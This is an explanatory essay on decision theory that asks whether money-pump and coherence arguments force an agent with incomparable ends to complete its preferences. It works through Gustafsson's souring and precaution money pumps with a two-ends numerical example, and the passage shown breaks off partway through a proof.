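# Do coherence arguments force an agent with incomparable ends to complete its preferences?

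## What are incomplete preferences, and what is a coherence argument?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose given its beliefs and preferences. In its standard model, expected utility theory, each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The model assumes that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real agents often seem to have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. For example, a charity that wants both to relieve poverty and to protect forests may prefer neither of two projects and still not think them equally good.

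Coherence arguments are meant to show that incomplete preferences are a defect, because an agent with such preferences can end up with less of something it wants and no more of anything else, through choices that its preferences allow. If so, an agent with several final ends (things it values for their own sake) has a reason to settle how much of one end is worth how much of another. Judging these arguments requires precise terms, especially to distinguish having no preference from being indifferent.

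### Preference, indifference and gaps

One relation is enough to define all the others. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of the axioms of expected utility theory, starts from "at least as preferred as". This is weak preference, written X ≿ Y. From it come three further relations:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: the agent weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
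- Indifference, X ∼ Y: the agent weakly prefers each to the other.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: the agent weakly prefers neither to the other. "Incomparable for the agent" means the same.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It rules out only gaps, where the agent weakly prefers neither option. Transitivity requires that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. Below, "prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers".

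These definitions do not yet give a gap any practical meaning. As Gustafsson points out, one could take an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and relabel all its indifferences as gaps, and the agent would be no easier to exploit. The practical difference lies in how the agent responds to small changes in its options. A souring of an option A, written A−, is a version slightly worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A sweetening is the reverse. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any souring of one makes it prefer the other, but if it has a gap between them, the gap remains after some sourings.

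Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, gives two cases in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills will not care which they get, but if an eleventh bill is added to one pot, they will want that one. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar bill to the egg need not produce one. A large enough sum might decide the matter.

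A single choice shows little about an agent's ranking, because an agent can pick arbitrarily between incomparable options. A short series of choices shows more. In a comment under his essay, Thornley describes an agent that chooses A over B and then, offered the swap, gives up A for B. Evidently it prefers neither. The agent is then offered A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so one that refuses must have a gap in its preferences. The test works only if the observer already knows something about the agent, for instance that it likes money. Without such knowledge, the observer can fit some utility function to any behaviour.

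### An agent with two ends

We will use one small numerical example throughout. An agent has two final ends and scores every option on each separately, so (10, 0) means ten points on the first end and none on the second. If the first end has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, an option (x, y) is worth wx + (1 − w)y. The agent has not settled on a single weight and admits every w from 0.4 to 0.6. It weakly prefers one option to another only if the first is worth at least as much at every one of those weights.

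| Option | Scores | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A− | (9, 0) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| A−− | (8, 0) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| B | (0, 10) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B− | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

An option's value is linear in w, so if one option is worth more than another at both extreme weights, it is worth more at every weight between them. A is worth more than A− at both extremes, and A− more than A−−, so the agent prefers A to A− and A− to A−−. It prefers B to B− for the same reason. At w = 0.6, every A option is worth more than every B option, since the worst A option is worth 4.8 and the best B option 4.0. At w = 0.4 the order is reversed, since the best A option is worth 4.0 and the worst B option 5.4. Every A option is therefore in a gap with every B option.

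The souring test gives the expected result. A and B are in a gap, and the gap remains if A loses one, two or three points, since even (7, 0) is worth 4.2 at w = 0.6, which is more than B is worth at that weight. Losing a fourth point closes the gap, because (6, 0) is worth less than B at every admissible weight. By contrast, an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 values A and B at 5 each and is indifferent between them, so it prefers B as soon as A loses a point.

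The two-ends agent's preferences are transitive, because if X is worth at least as much as Y at every weight, and Y at least as much as Z, then X is worth at least as much as Z at every weight. Its gaps are not transitive, since A is in a gap with B, and B with A−, but the agent prefers A to A−. If an agent with transitive preferences were instead indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, it would also have to be indifferent between A and A−. The case for a sure loss starts from this difference, because an agent with gaps can swap A for B and then B for A− without ever choosing something it likes less than what it gives up.

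A common rule permits an agent with incomplete preferences to choose any maximal option, meaning one to which no other available option is strictly preferred. Out of A, A− and B, the maximal options are A and B. If A is unavailable, they are A− and B. For gaps, Gustafsson holds that choosing either of two incomparable options is not irrational, but that neither choice is positively permitted. He adds that his arguments don't depend on this distinction.

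A completion is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every strict preference and indifference the agent already has. Any single weight w strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 gives one. (At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, a few strict preferences would become ties.) With w = 0.55, the order from best to worst is A, A−, B, A−−, B−, but with w = 0.45 it is B, B−, A, A−, A−−. The agent's present preferences give no reason to choose one of these completions over the other.

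### From preferences to losses

The best-known coherence argument is about circular preferences, not incomplete ones. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955. A dean has three contracts, for a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full post to the associate one, and the associate post to the assistant one, because of prestige. But he prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. He starts with the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less.

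A money pump is a series of choices like this, in which an agent acts on its preferences and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. A coherence argument generalises this idea to show that preferences of a certain kind lead the agent, in some possible situation, to a dominated result, which is worse than another it could have had in some respect it cares about and better in none. The agent can lose time or opportunity instead of money, and no swindler needs to be involved.

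Philosophers make such arguments precise by drawing the situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses at choice nodes, luck decides at chance nodes, and the branches end in outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a plan as a specification of what to choose at every node the agent can still reach while following it. Suppose the agent can take A at the first node or move on to a second, where it chooses between B and B−. It has three plans: take A, move on and take B, or move on and take B−. The second plan dominates the third, and an agent that prefers B to B− will never carry out the third, so the two-ends agent is safe in this tree. A money pump against gaps needs a tree in which the agent can carry out a dominated plan while every step looks acceptable.

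The agent must also know the whole decision tree in advance, because losing to someone with better information is a result of bad luck or ignorance and isn't evidence against the agent's preferences.

Even a successful money pump shows only that the agent loses in one particular situation. Concluding that its preferences are irrational takes further premises. One of Gustafsson's is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Another is that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation, including those with no pump. He reasons that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on luck, so it does not matter how rare the pumps are.

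Writers on AI safety usually want a different conclusion, a forecast of what capable systems will be like. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a line of thought, based on coherence arguments, that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals consistently. This forecast could be right or wrong whether or not gaps are irrational.

### The theorem that assumes what it should prove

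In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. The fourth, continuity, requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

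Completeness is thus a premise, and anyone who cites the theorem to show that an agent must rank everything has assumed the point at issue. The theorem does imply that no utility function represents the preferences of an agent with gaps in the standard sense. But this only describes the agent, since the theorem doesn't involve decision trees, trades or losses. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) recalls that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the theorem, themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was an appropriate idealisation.

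Thornley examined the other results that writers on AI have cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none establishes it. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem derive a utility function from conditions on preferences, without any reference to loss. Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief, and shows that they have the structure of probabilities if they meet certain conditions.

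Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss. If and only if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But this constrains beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the claim. According to the theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. However, the theorem assumes that preferences over results are already complete and transitive.

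Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for a full ranking. The two-ends agent is a counterexample, because its preferences have no cycles but it still cannot rank A against B.

The title of Thornley's essay annoyed people. One commenter objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, since it takes four intuitive properties and shows that agents which have them behave as if they maximise utility. By Thornley's standard, the commenter argued, Arrow's impossibility theorem would not really be about voting, because it too starts from assumptions about what good voting looks like. Another critic proved a small theorem of the disputed kind.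 If an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip extracts money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is far weaker than maximising expected utility. The critic also acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move assumes completeness from the start.

The critics have a point about the term "coherence theorem", since all theorems have premises and a plain-English summary will leave some of them out. But Thornley's definition is not a straw man. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site much used in AI safety, gives the general idea that if no consistent global ordering fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be executing dominated strategies. A reader would be unlikely to guess from this that the theorems assume completeness. The critic who offered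 the small theorem also conceded that no coherence theorems exist on Thornley's definition.

A later argument does without trades and swindlers. In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider a world that moves step by step from one state to another, with no chance involved, and an agent that cares only about the final state. Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other at each step, and its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in state S, it chooses S over every other state, so the policy can be optimal only if S is among the best final states. This holds for every starting state, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy has this defect exactly when its conflicting choices link all the final states in a chain.

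The result is sound, and it shows that coherence can be a substantive requirement even when nobody is running a money pump. But it does not show that a coherent agent must have complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell assign each final state a number, which already ranks them all, and when a policy picks A from one position and B from another, they infer that A and B have equal value. An agent with a preference gap between A and B can make the same choices. For example, the two-ends agent could move from A− to A and from B− to B, and otherwise stay where it is. This policy is optimal for values that rank A and B equal highest, so it is not incoherent under the theorem, and an observer using their method would mistake the agent's gap for a tie.

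Setting the theorems aside, the case for completeness rests on money-pump arguments. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although his argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms. If his argument for completeness fails, the other three lose their support for that premise.

### Utility without completeness

An agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. The utility of a lottery is still the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and if the agent prefers X to Y, X still has the higher utility. But X can also have the higher utility when the agent does not prefer it to Y. For example, one utility function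 for the two-ends agent sets w = 0.5. A then has a utility of 5 and A− has 4.5, as the agent's preference for A requires. B also has a utility of 5, which is more than A−, though the agent does not prefer B to A−. The function is not unique, because w = 0.45 would work equally well.

In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that the paper's Theorem B was false as stated, but that it holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the preference order or if one strengthens a continuity assumption. The two-ends agent meets the first condition because two linear functions, one for each extreme weight, determine all its preferences.

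A single function of Aumann's kind loses information, because nobody can tell from it which of its rankings the agent holds. Later work keeps this information by using a set of functions. In the definition that McCarthy and colleagues use, a set of utility functions represents an agent if the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as much as Y. The two-ends agent can be represented this way, with one function for each admissible weight. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that when the prizes form a compact metric space (as any finite list of prizes does), preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, and that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. McCarthy and colleagues showed that independence and a standard continuity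 condition guarantee a representation only in spaces with at most countably many dimensions.

A theory of choice under risk can therefore work without completeness, but that doesn't settle whether a rational agent may have incomplete preferences. Aumann thought all the axioms of expected utility were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, many philosophers agree with him because they think rationality governs the judgements an agent has and doesn't require it to have more. Most decision theorists, according to the same entry, follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent's preferences could be completed without violating any other requirement of rationality. The two-ends agent meets this requirement because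 any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would complete its preferences in this way, and meeting it doesn't commit the agent to choosing a weight.

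## Why might a rational agent leave two ends unranked?

The usual defence of preferential gaps starts from hard choices. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, since a slight improvement to the legal career would not obviously make it the better one. Defenders of gaps hold that this person is making no mistake, because the two careers serve different ends and the person's values don't determine how much of one end makes up for a loss of the other.

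### The small-improvement argument

The reasoning behind Raz's example is now called the small-improvement argument. It reverses the souring test, improving one option instead of making it worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Let L be the legal career, L+ the same career with a slightly higher salary, and C the career as a clarinettist.

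1. The agent prefers neither L to C nor C to L.
2. The agent prefers L+ to L.
3. The agent does not prefer L+ to C.
4. So the agent is not indifferent between L and C.
5. So the agent has a gap between L and C.

Step 4 relies on transitivity. Suppose the agent were indifferent between L and C. It weakly prefers L+ to L, and L to C, so it would weakly prefer L+ to C. If it also weakly preferred C to L+, it would weakly prefer L to L+ by way of C, which contradicts premise 2. So it would strictly prefer L+ to C, which contradicts premise 3.

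The two-ends agent satisfies all three premises if A replaces L and B replaces C. The agent prefers (11, 0) to A, which is (10, 0), but at w = 0.4 the improved option is worth only 4.4, while B is worth 6. The agent leaves the improved option and B unranked until the improvement reaches (15, 0), which is worth at least as much as B at every admissible weight.

The improvement must be in the respect that matters to the choice. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that some versions of the argument add an arbitrary benefit, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, which may have had no bearing on the original comparison. An opponent can then object that the premises compare the options in different respects. A higher salary avoids this problem if the person was already weighing income.

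The argument shows that anyone with these three attitudes has a gap in their preferences, but not that the attitudes are rational. For that, its defenders rely on the example. Chang cites empirical work suggesting that people do make such judgements, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and conclude that decision theory should make room for them. Common attitudes can still be irrational, so a stronger consideration is that it's hard to say what mistake the would-be clarinettist makes when a small rise in a lawyer's salary doesn't lead them to prefer law.

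Thomas Raleigh, in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that someone who is sure of completeness can accept the three premises and conclude instead that transitivity fails. On this reading, the person is indifferent between L and C, and between C and L+, but prefers L+ to L. Raleigh concludes that the argument has force only for those who already have independent reasons to trust transitivity more than completeness. This is a fair point, but it does little to help a defender of expected utility theory, who needs both axioms and must give up one of them if all three premises can be true of a rational person.

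Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued that the two main premises of the small-improvement argument conflict, so nobody should accept both. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one premise removes the conflict.

### Four readings of the hard case

Raz took the example at face value. He called two things incommensurable if it is false that ["either one is better than the other or they are of equal value"](#), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. On this reading, the gap in the agent's preferences matches a gap in the values themselves, so requiring the agent to rank the careers would require it to believe something false. Others use "incommensurable" to mean only that no common unit measures both things. That alone doesn't produce gaps, because people can often rank things without a common unit. As Chang says, a lifetime achievement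 contributes more to a person's well-being than an apple pie, though no unit measures both.

Raz also thought that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. According to Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Raz held that most people would be indignant if offered money to give up a friend, and that anyone who lacked this reaction could not be a friend at all. The indignation is weak evidence that friendship and money are unranked, since someone who ranked friendship above any sum of money would also refuse.

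Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that they are incomparable. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that calling them equally creative seems wrong. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang's principle is that when two things differ greatly in kind, a small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applied at each step back up the series, the principle implies that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

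The two-ends agent prefers B to (6, 0) but does not rank B against (7, 0), so one extra point on one end is enough to remove the ranking. Someone who accepts Chang's principle must say that B and (7, 0) are still comparable, but in a fourth way. Someone who allows a range of weights has no reason to accept the principle, because one point can be enough to make weights within the range disagree about which option is better.

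This dispute makes little difference to the question of completeness, because an agent that regards two options as on a par weakly prefers neither to the other, and so has a gap as defined here. The philosopher Boot, who thinks the small-improvement argument supports Raz and not Chang, adds that parity would not solve the problem of justifying a choice, because the problem arises when none of the three ordinary relations holds. Chang holds that an agent can settle such a choice by committing itself to one option.

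John Broome has defended a more conservative reading, that "better than" is vague. For some people, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. An example from Aumann, which Gustafsson retells, shows how this differs from Raz's reading. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. On Raz's reading, there can be a range of probabilities in between at which neither option is better and they are not equally good. On Broome's, the lottery is better, worse or equally good at every probability, but within that range it is indeterminate which.

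Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relied on his collapsing principle, that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose the salary of the legal career rises step by step, passing through a zone where the two careers are incommensurable before the legal career becomes better than the clarinet. Because "better than" is vague, there should be borderline salaries at the top of this zone, where it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. But at those salaries it is false that the clarinet is better, so by the collapsing principle the legal career is better, and the salaries are not borderline after all. Since Broome thought nobody could deny that such comparisons have borderline cases, he concluded that there is no zone of incommensurability.

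Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Without the principle, vagueness and incommensurability can coexist. But Broome's reading doesn't require them to be incompatible. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, and if vagueness explains the hard cases, there may be no need to posit anything more mysterious.

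The small-improvement argument cannot rule out this reading. Its first premise, applied to values, is that neither career is better, and on Broome's view that premise is neither true nor false. Espinoza made this criticism in *The small improvement argument* (2008), and Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness and that parity therefore needs a separate defence. She argues, in part, that if it were merely indeterminate what one should do, one could always rationally choose arbitrarily, and that this would leave out what makes such choices hard. Her reply will persuade only those who already think that an arbitrary choice of career would miss something.

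These three readings are about value, and an agent's preferences need not have the same structure. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity between X and Y as a case where it is rationally permissible to prefer X to Y and also permissible to prefer Y to X. If he is right, a person could prefer one of two careers that are on a par, and their preferences could be complete. So even if Raz or Chang is right about value, defending gaps in preferences requires the further premise that an agent may also respond by neither preferring one option nor being indifferent.

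### Incomplete or indeterminate?

On the fourth reading, the agent's own attitudes are vague. The person prefers law, prefers the clarinet, or is indifferent, but it is indeterminate which. On this view their preferences are complete, so the hard case is not a counterexample to completeness.

The table of values for the two-ends agent fits both incomplete and indeterminate preferences. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* describes how a set of complete rankings can represent either. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, the statements "it weakly prefers A to B" and "it weakly prefers B to A" are both false. If they are indeterminate, each weight is one way of making them precise. At every weight, the agent weakly prefers one of the two to the other, so it is true that it weakly prefers A to B or B to A. But the direction changes from weight to weight, so each statement on its own is neither true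 nor false.

Gustafsson (2016) argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they may be indeterminate and must be complete. Suppose an agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but does not weakly prefer X to Z. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer Z to X. It then has a reason to trade X for Z, and its other preferences allow it to trade Z for Y and Y for X, so a swindler can exploit it by leading it around this circle. If its preferences may be incomplete, it may instead leave X and Z unranked. It can then keep X, because nothing requires it to trade X for Z.

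An agent whose preferences are indeterminate can't avoid the circle this way. If it is definitely true that the agent does not weakly prefer X to Z, then every way of making its complete preferences precise puts Z above X, and so each contains the circle. The argument for transitivity can therefore still work if hard choices involve indeterminacy, but if they involve gaps, it first needs a separate argument against gaps.

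### Are gaps only unfinished thinking?

The person in Raz's example may just not have thought hard enough. In his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished tentative incompleteness, which further thought or information might remove, from assertive incompleteness, where the agent's considered view is that the options have no ranking. If all incompleteness were tentative, completeness would be a reasonable ideal for an agent with enough time.

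In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson responds to the complaint that completeness would require a person to form an opinion about every possible pair of options. He suggests that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y if one compared them. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a small procedure for producing any sum when someone needs it. Similarly, a person can have complete preferences without having considered most pairs, so long as they have a way of reaching a ranking for any pair that comes up.

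Many apparent gaps disappear on this account, because a person who has never compared two options may already have a preference between them. A real gap exists only if the comparison finishes without producing a ranking, as it does when the two-ends agent compares A with B. More computing would not produce a ranking, just as it would not give a calculator an answer to one divided by zero.

It is harder to show that people have gaps of this kind. Chang's best evidence is a case where ignorance seems to play no part. Someone chooses between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to them right now. They try both and judge that neither tastes better. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie with cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight to be sure of, they can add a second dollop and some cinnamon. Chang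 thinks the person has authority over how things taste to them, so there is no hidden fact to discover. She makes the same point about a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

However, this defence doesn't rule out that the person has a complete ranking but can't always discern it. A person can easily tell that pie with cream tastes better than pie without it, because the two are so alike, but may be much less accurate when comparing pie with sorbet. An improvement large enough to notice in the first comparison could be too small to notice in the second. Having authority over each taste doesn't guarantee that a person can accurately compare two very different ones. Bradley lists limited access to one's own preferences among the possible causes of incompleteness.

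Careers are harder still, because nobody can try both. Chang replies that the standard for choosing is practical certainty, not knowledge. Someone on the way to work can be certain enough of having turned off the kitchen lights to keep going. Chang thinks a person can be certain in the same way that neither career is better and that the two are not equally good. She allows that practical certainty requires more when the stakes are high, so her claim is weakest for the most important choices.

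But the suspicion about unfinished thinking also needs support. Showing that all gaps are tentative would require showing that full information and reflection always lead to a ranking, and nobody has observed a fully informed agent who has finished reflecting. Derek Parfit held that some comparisons would remain imprecise even "if we knew the full facts", while other philosophers hold that the options have a ranking we cannot discover. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a person must choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, and his difficulty is hard to describe as a lack of information. He could end it by deciding, but this would create a preference rather than reveal one that further comparison would have found.

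Gustafsson's case against gaps doesn't depend on this suspicion. He accepts that an agent can be perplexed by a comparison, but argues that its preferences are then irrational because of what they could lead it to do.

### Choosing without a ranking

An agent with a lasting gap in its preferences still has to act. Sen argued that it should choose a maximal option, one that no alternative is better than, and not insist on an optimal one, which is at least as good as every alternative. He reinterpreted the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. If the ass cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving. A reasonable choice therefore does not require complete preferences. Similarly, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) argue in *Small amendment arguments* that the small-improvement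 argument and its variants need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule in his 1986 book, also called *Hard Choices*. Levi thought a person whose values conflict may have to act before resolving the conflict, and need not pretend to have resolved it. Until they resolve it, they should treat several ways of evaluating the options as permissible, and choose only an option that is best according to at least one of them.

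Sen's and Levi's rules can disagree when there are three or more options. Suppose the two-ends agent can choose A, B or a compromise D that scores (4.9, 4.9). D is worth 4.9 at every weight. A is worth less than this at w = 0.4 and more at w = 0.6, while B is worth more at 0.4 and less at 0.6. D is therefore unranked against both, which makes it maximal, so Sen's rule permits it. But at every weight either A or B is worth at least 5, so D is never best and Levi's rule forbids it.

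With only two options, the rules almost always agree. Both allow the agent to swap A for B, which is better at w = 0.4, and later to swap B for A−, which is better at w = 0.6. Bradley accepts that rational preferences can be incomplete, but concludes from similar sequences that a maximal option is not always permissible.

Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) reports that Levi accepted arguments from the bad consequences of choices made at a single time, but held that arguments from a series of choices over time have no validity at all. If Levi was right, no money pump of the usual kind could count against gaps in an agent's preferences. Rabinowicz disagrees with Levi, but he thinks money pumps support only a conditional conclusion, that agents who want to be able to safely make their decisions in a disunified way had better satisfy the constraints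 on preferences. He doesn't think they show that any such constraint is rational in itself.

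## How can an agent with a preferential gap be led to a sure loss?

An agent with a gap may swap A for B and then B for A−, but if it sees both offers coming it may decline one of them, so the two swaps are not yet a convincing money pump. Gustafsson therefore considers three decision trees for agents that know which choices they will face and keep the same preferences throughout. An agent with a gap may suffer a loss in the Single-Souring and Dual-Souring Money Pumps, and Gustafsson argues that it must suffer one in the Precaution Money Pump.

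### Losses the agent can avoid

The Single-Souring Money Pump turns the two swaps into a tree with two choice nodes. The two-ends agent starts with A.

- Node 1: keep A, or give it up and go on to node 2.
- Node 2: take B or A−.

The agent has a gap between every A option and every B option, so neither choice at node 2 is irrational. This causes trouble for backward induction, in which an agent predicts its last choice first and works back to the present one. At node 1 the agent can't tell from its preferences whether going on would end in B or in A−. It doesn't prefer A to B, so going on may seem acceptable. But if it then takes A−, it gets nine points on the first end when it could have kept ten, and it gains nothing on the second.

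A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to take every step that leads to the loss. It is non-forcing if rationality permits every step but does not require all of them. Gustafsson and Espinoza introduced this distinction in 2010. The Single-Souring pump is non-forcing because the agent could just as reasonably take B at node 2.

That makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, who hopes to gain a point for nothing but may just trade B for A. It is also a weak argument against gaps. One agent can go through the tree and finish with B while another with the same gaps finishes with A−, so the gaps alone don't explain the loss. An agent might also follow a further rule that prevents the loss without conflicting with any of its preferences.

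The simplest way to avoid the loss is never to give up A. This kind of caution doesn't help in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, because the agent has no safe option at the start.

- Node 1: go to node 2 or to node 3.
- Node 2: take B or A−.
- Node 3: take A or B−.

The agent has a preferential gap between its options at both later nodes. At node 2, it may take A−, although it could have had A by going to node 3. At node 3, it may take B−, although it could have had B by going to node 2. But the pump is still non-forcing, since the agent can always take B at node 2 or A at node 3. The exploiter's position is no better than before. An agent that starts with A and finishes with B− has something it doesn't rank below A, and the exploiter has given up B− to get A, so the agent has not paid for something it could have kept.

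Gustafsson holds that only exploitation counts against an agent's preferences, meaning that the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Perhaps it is irrational enough that the agent took B− when it could have had B, even if no exploiter profits. Gustafsson replies that this standard would make money pumps much easier to construct but would prove too much. Imagine an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. The agent may stop at any point, but if it never stops, it has to return everything and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later, yet nobody would conclude that it is irrational to prefer more money to less.

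### The Precaution Money Pump

The third tree applies to agents careful enough to keep A in the Single-Souring pump. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires this care. Suppose an agent knows that it can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and X−, a souring of X. If it prefers X to X− and does not prefer Y to X−, he argues, it is rationally required to take X. He calls this requirement Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, which this report shortens to "the precaution principle".

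The agent again starts with A, and now has up to four choices.

- Node 1: take A−, or go on.
- Node 2: take A−−, or go on.
- Node 3: take B, or go on.
- Node 4: take A or B−.

An agent that goes on three times and then takes A has turned down every trade and still has what it started with. We can see why a careful agent with a preferential gap never gets that far by working backwards from the end.

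At node 4, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either.

At node 3, the agent can take B, or go on and end up with A or B−. B− is a souring of B, and the agent does not prefer A to B−. These facts meet the conditions of the precaution principle, with B as X and A as Y, so the agent must take B.

At node 2, the agent can therefore predict that continuing would lead to B, so it is in effect choosing between A−− and B. It also has a preferential gap between these, so it might choose either.

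At node 1, the agent can take A−, or go on and end up with A−− or B. A−− is a souring of A−, and the agent does not prefer B to A−−. The precaution principle applies again, so it must take A−.

The agent therefore gives up a point immediately, although it could have kept all ten by refusing every trade. The exploiter takes no risk, because the agent never reaches the nodes where it might end up with B.

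An agent that completes the two-ends agent's preferences by settling on any single weight in the range avoids the loss. At w = 0.55, A at node 4 is worth 5.5, which is more than any earlier offer, so the agent goes on at each node and keeps A. At w = 0.45, B at node 3 is worth 5.5, so the agent goes on from nodes 1 and 2 and takes B. If the precaution principle is correct, the two-ends agent itself does not avoid the loss.

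The loss can also be large. If the gaps persist despite small differences in money, an exploiter can add earlier rounds, with a slightly larger payment the earlier the round. The agent would then first choose between paying a large sum to be left alone and facing a long series of Precaution pumps.

A familiar worry about backward induction applies here. The agent reasons about what it would do at nodes 2, 3 and 4, but if going on at node 1 is irrational, it can reach those nodes only by first choosing irrationally, and it is unclear why it should still trust itself to be rational there. Gustafsson avoids this worry with a proof that makes a weaker assumption, namely that at any node the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, it is rational and trusts itself to be rational at other such nodes.

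1. Suppose the agent can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. Then it might take A or B− at node 4, so the precaution principle makes it irrational to go on at node 3. But then it can't reach node 4 without an irrational choice, so the supposition is false.
2. Suppose it can reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. By step 1, going on is irrational at node 1, 2 or 3, so it must be irrational at node 3, and the agent would take B there. Going on at node 1 could then lead to A−− or B, so the precaution principle makes it irrational. This supposition is false too.
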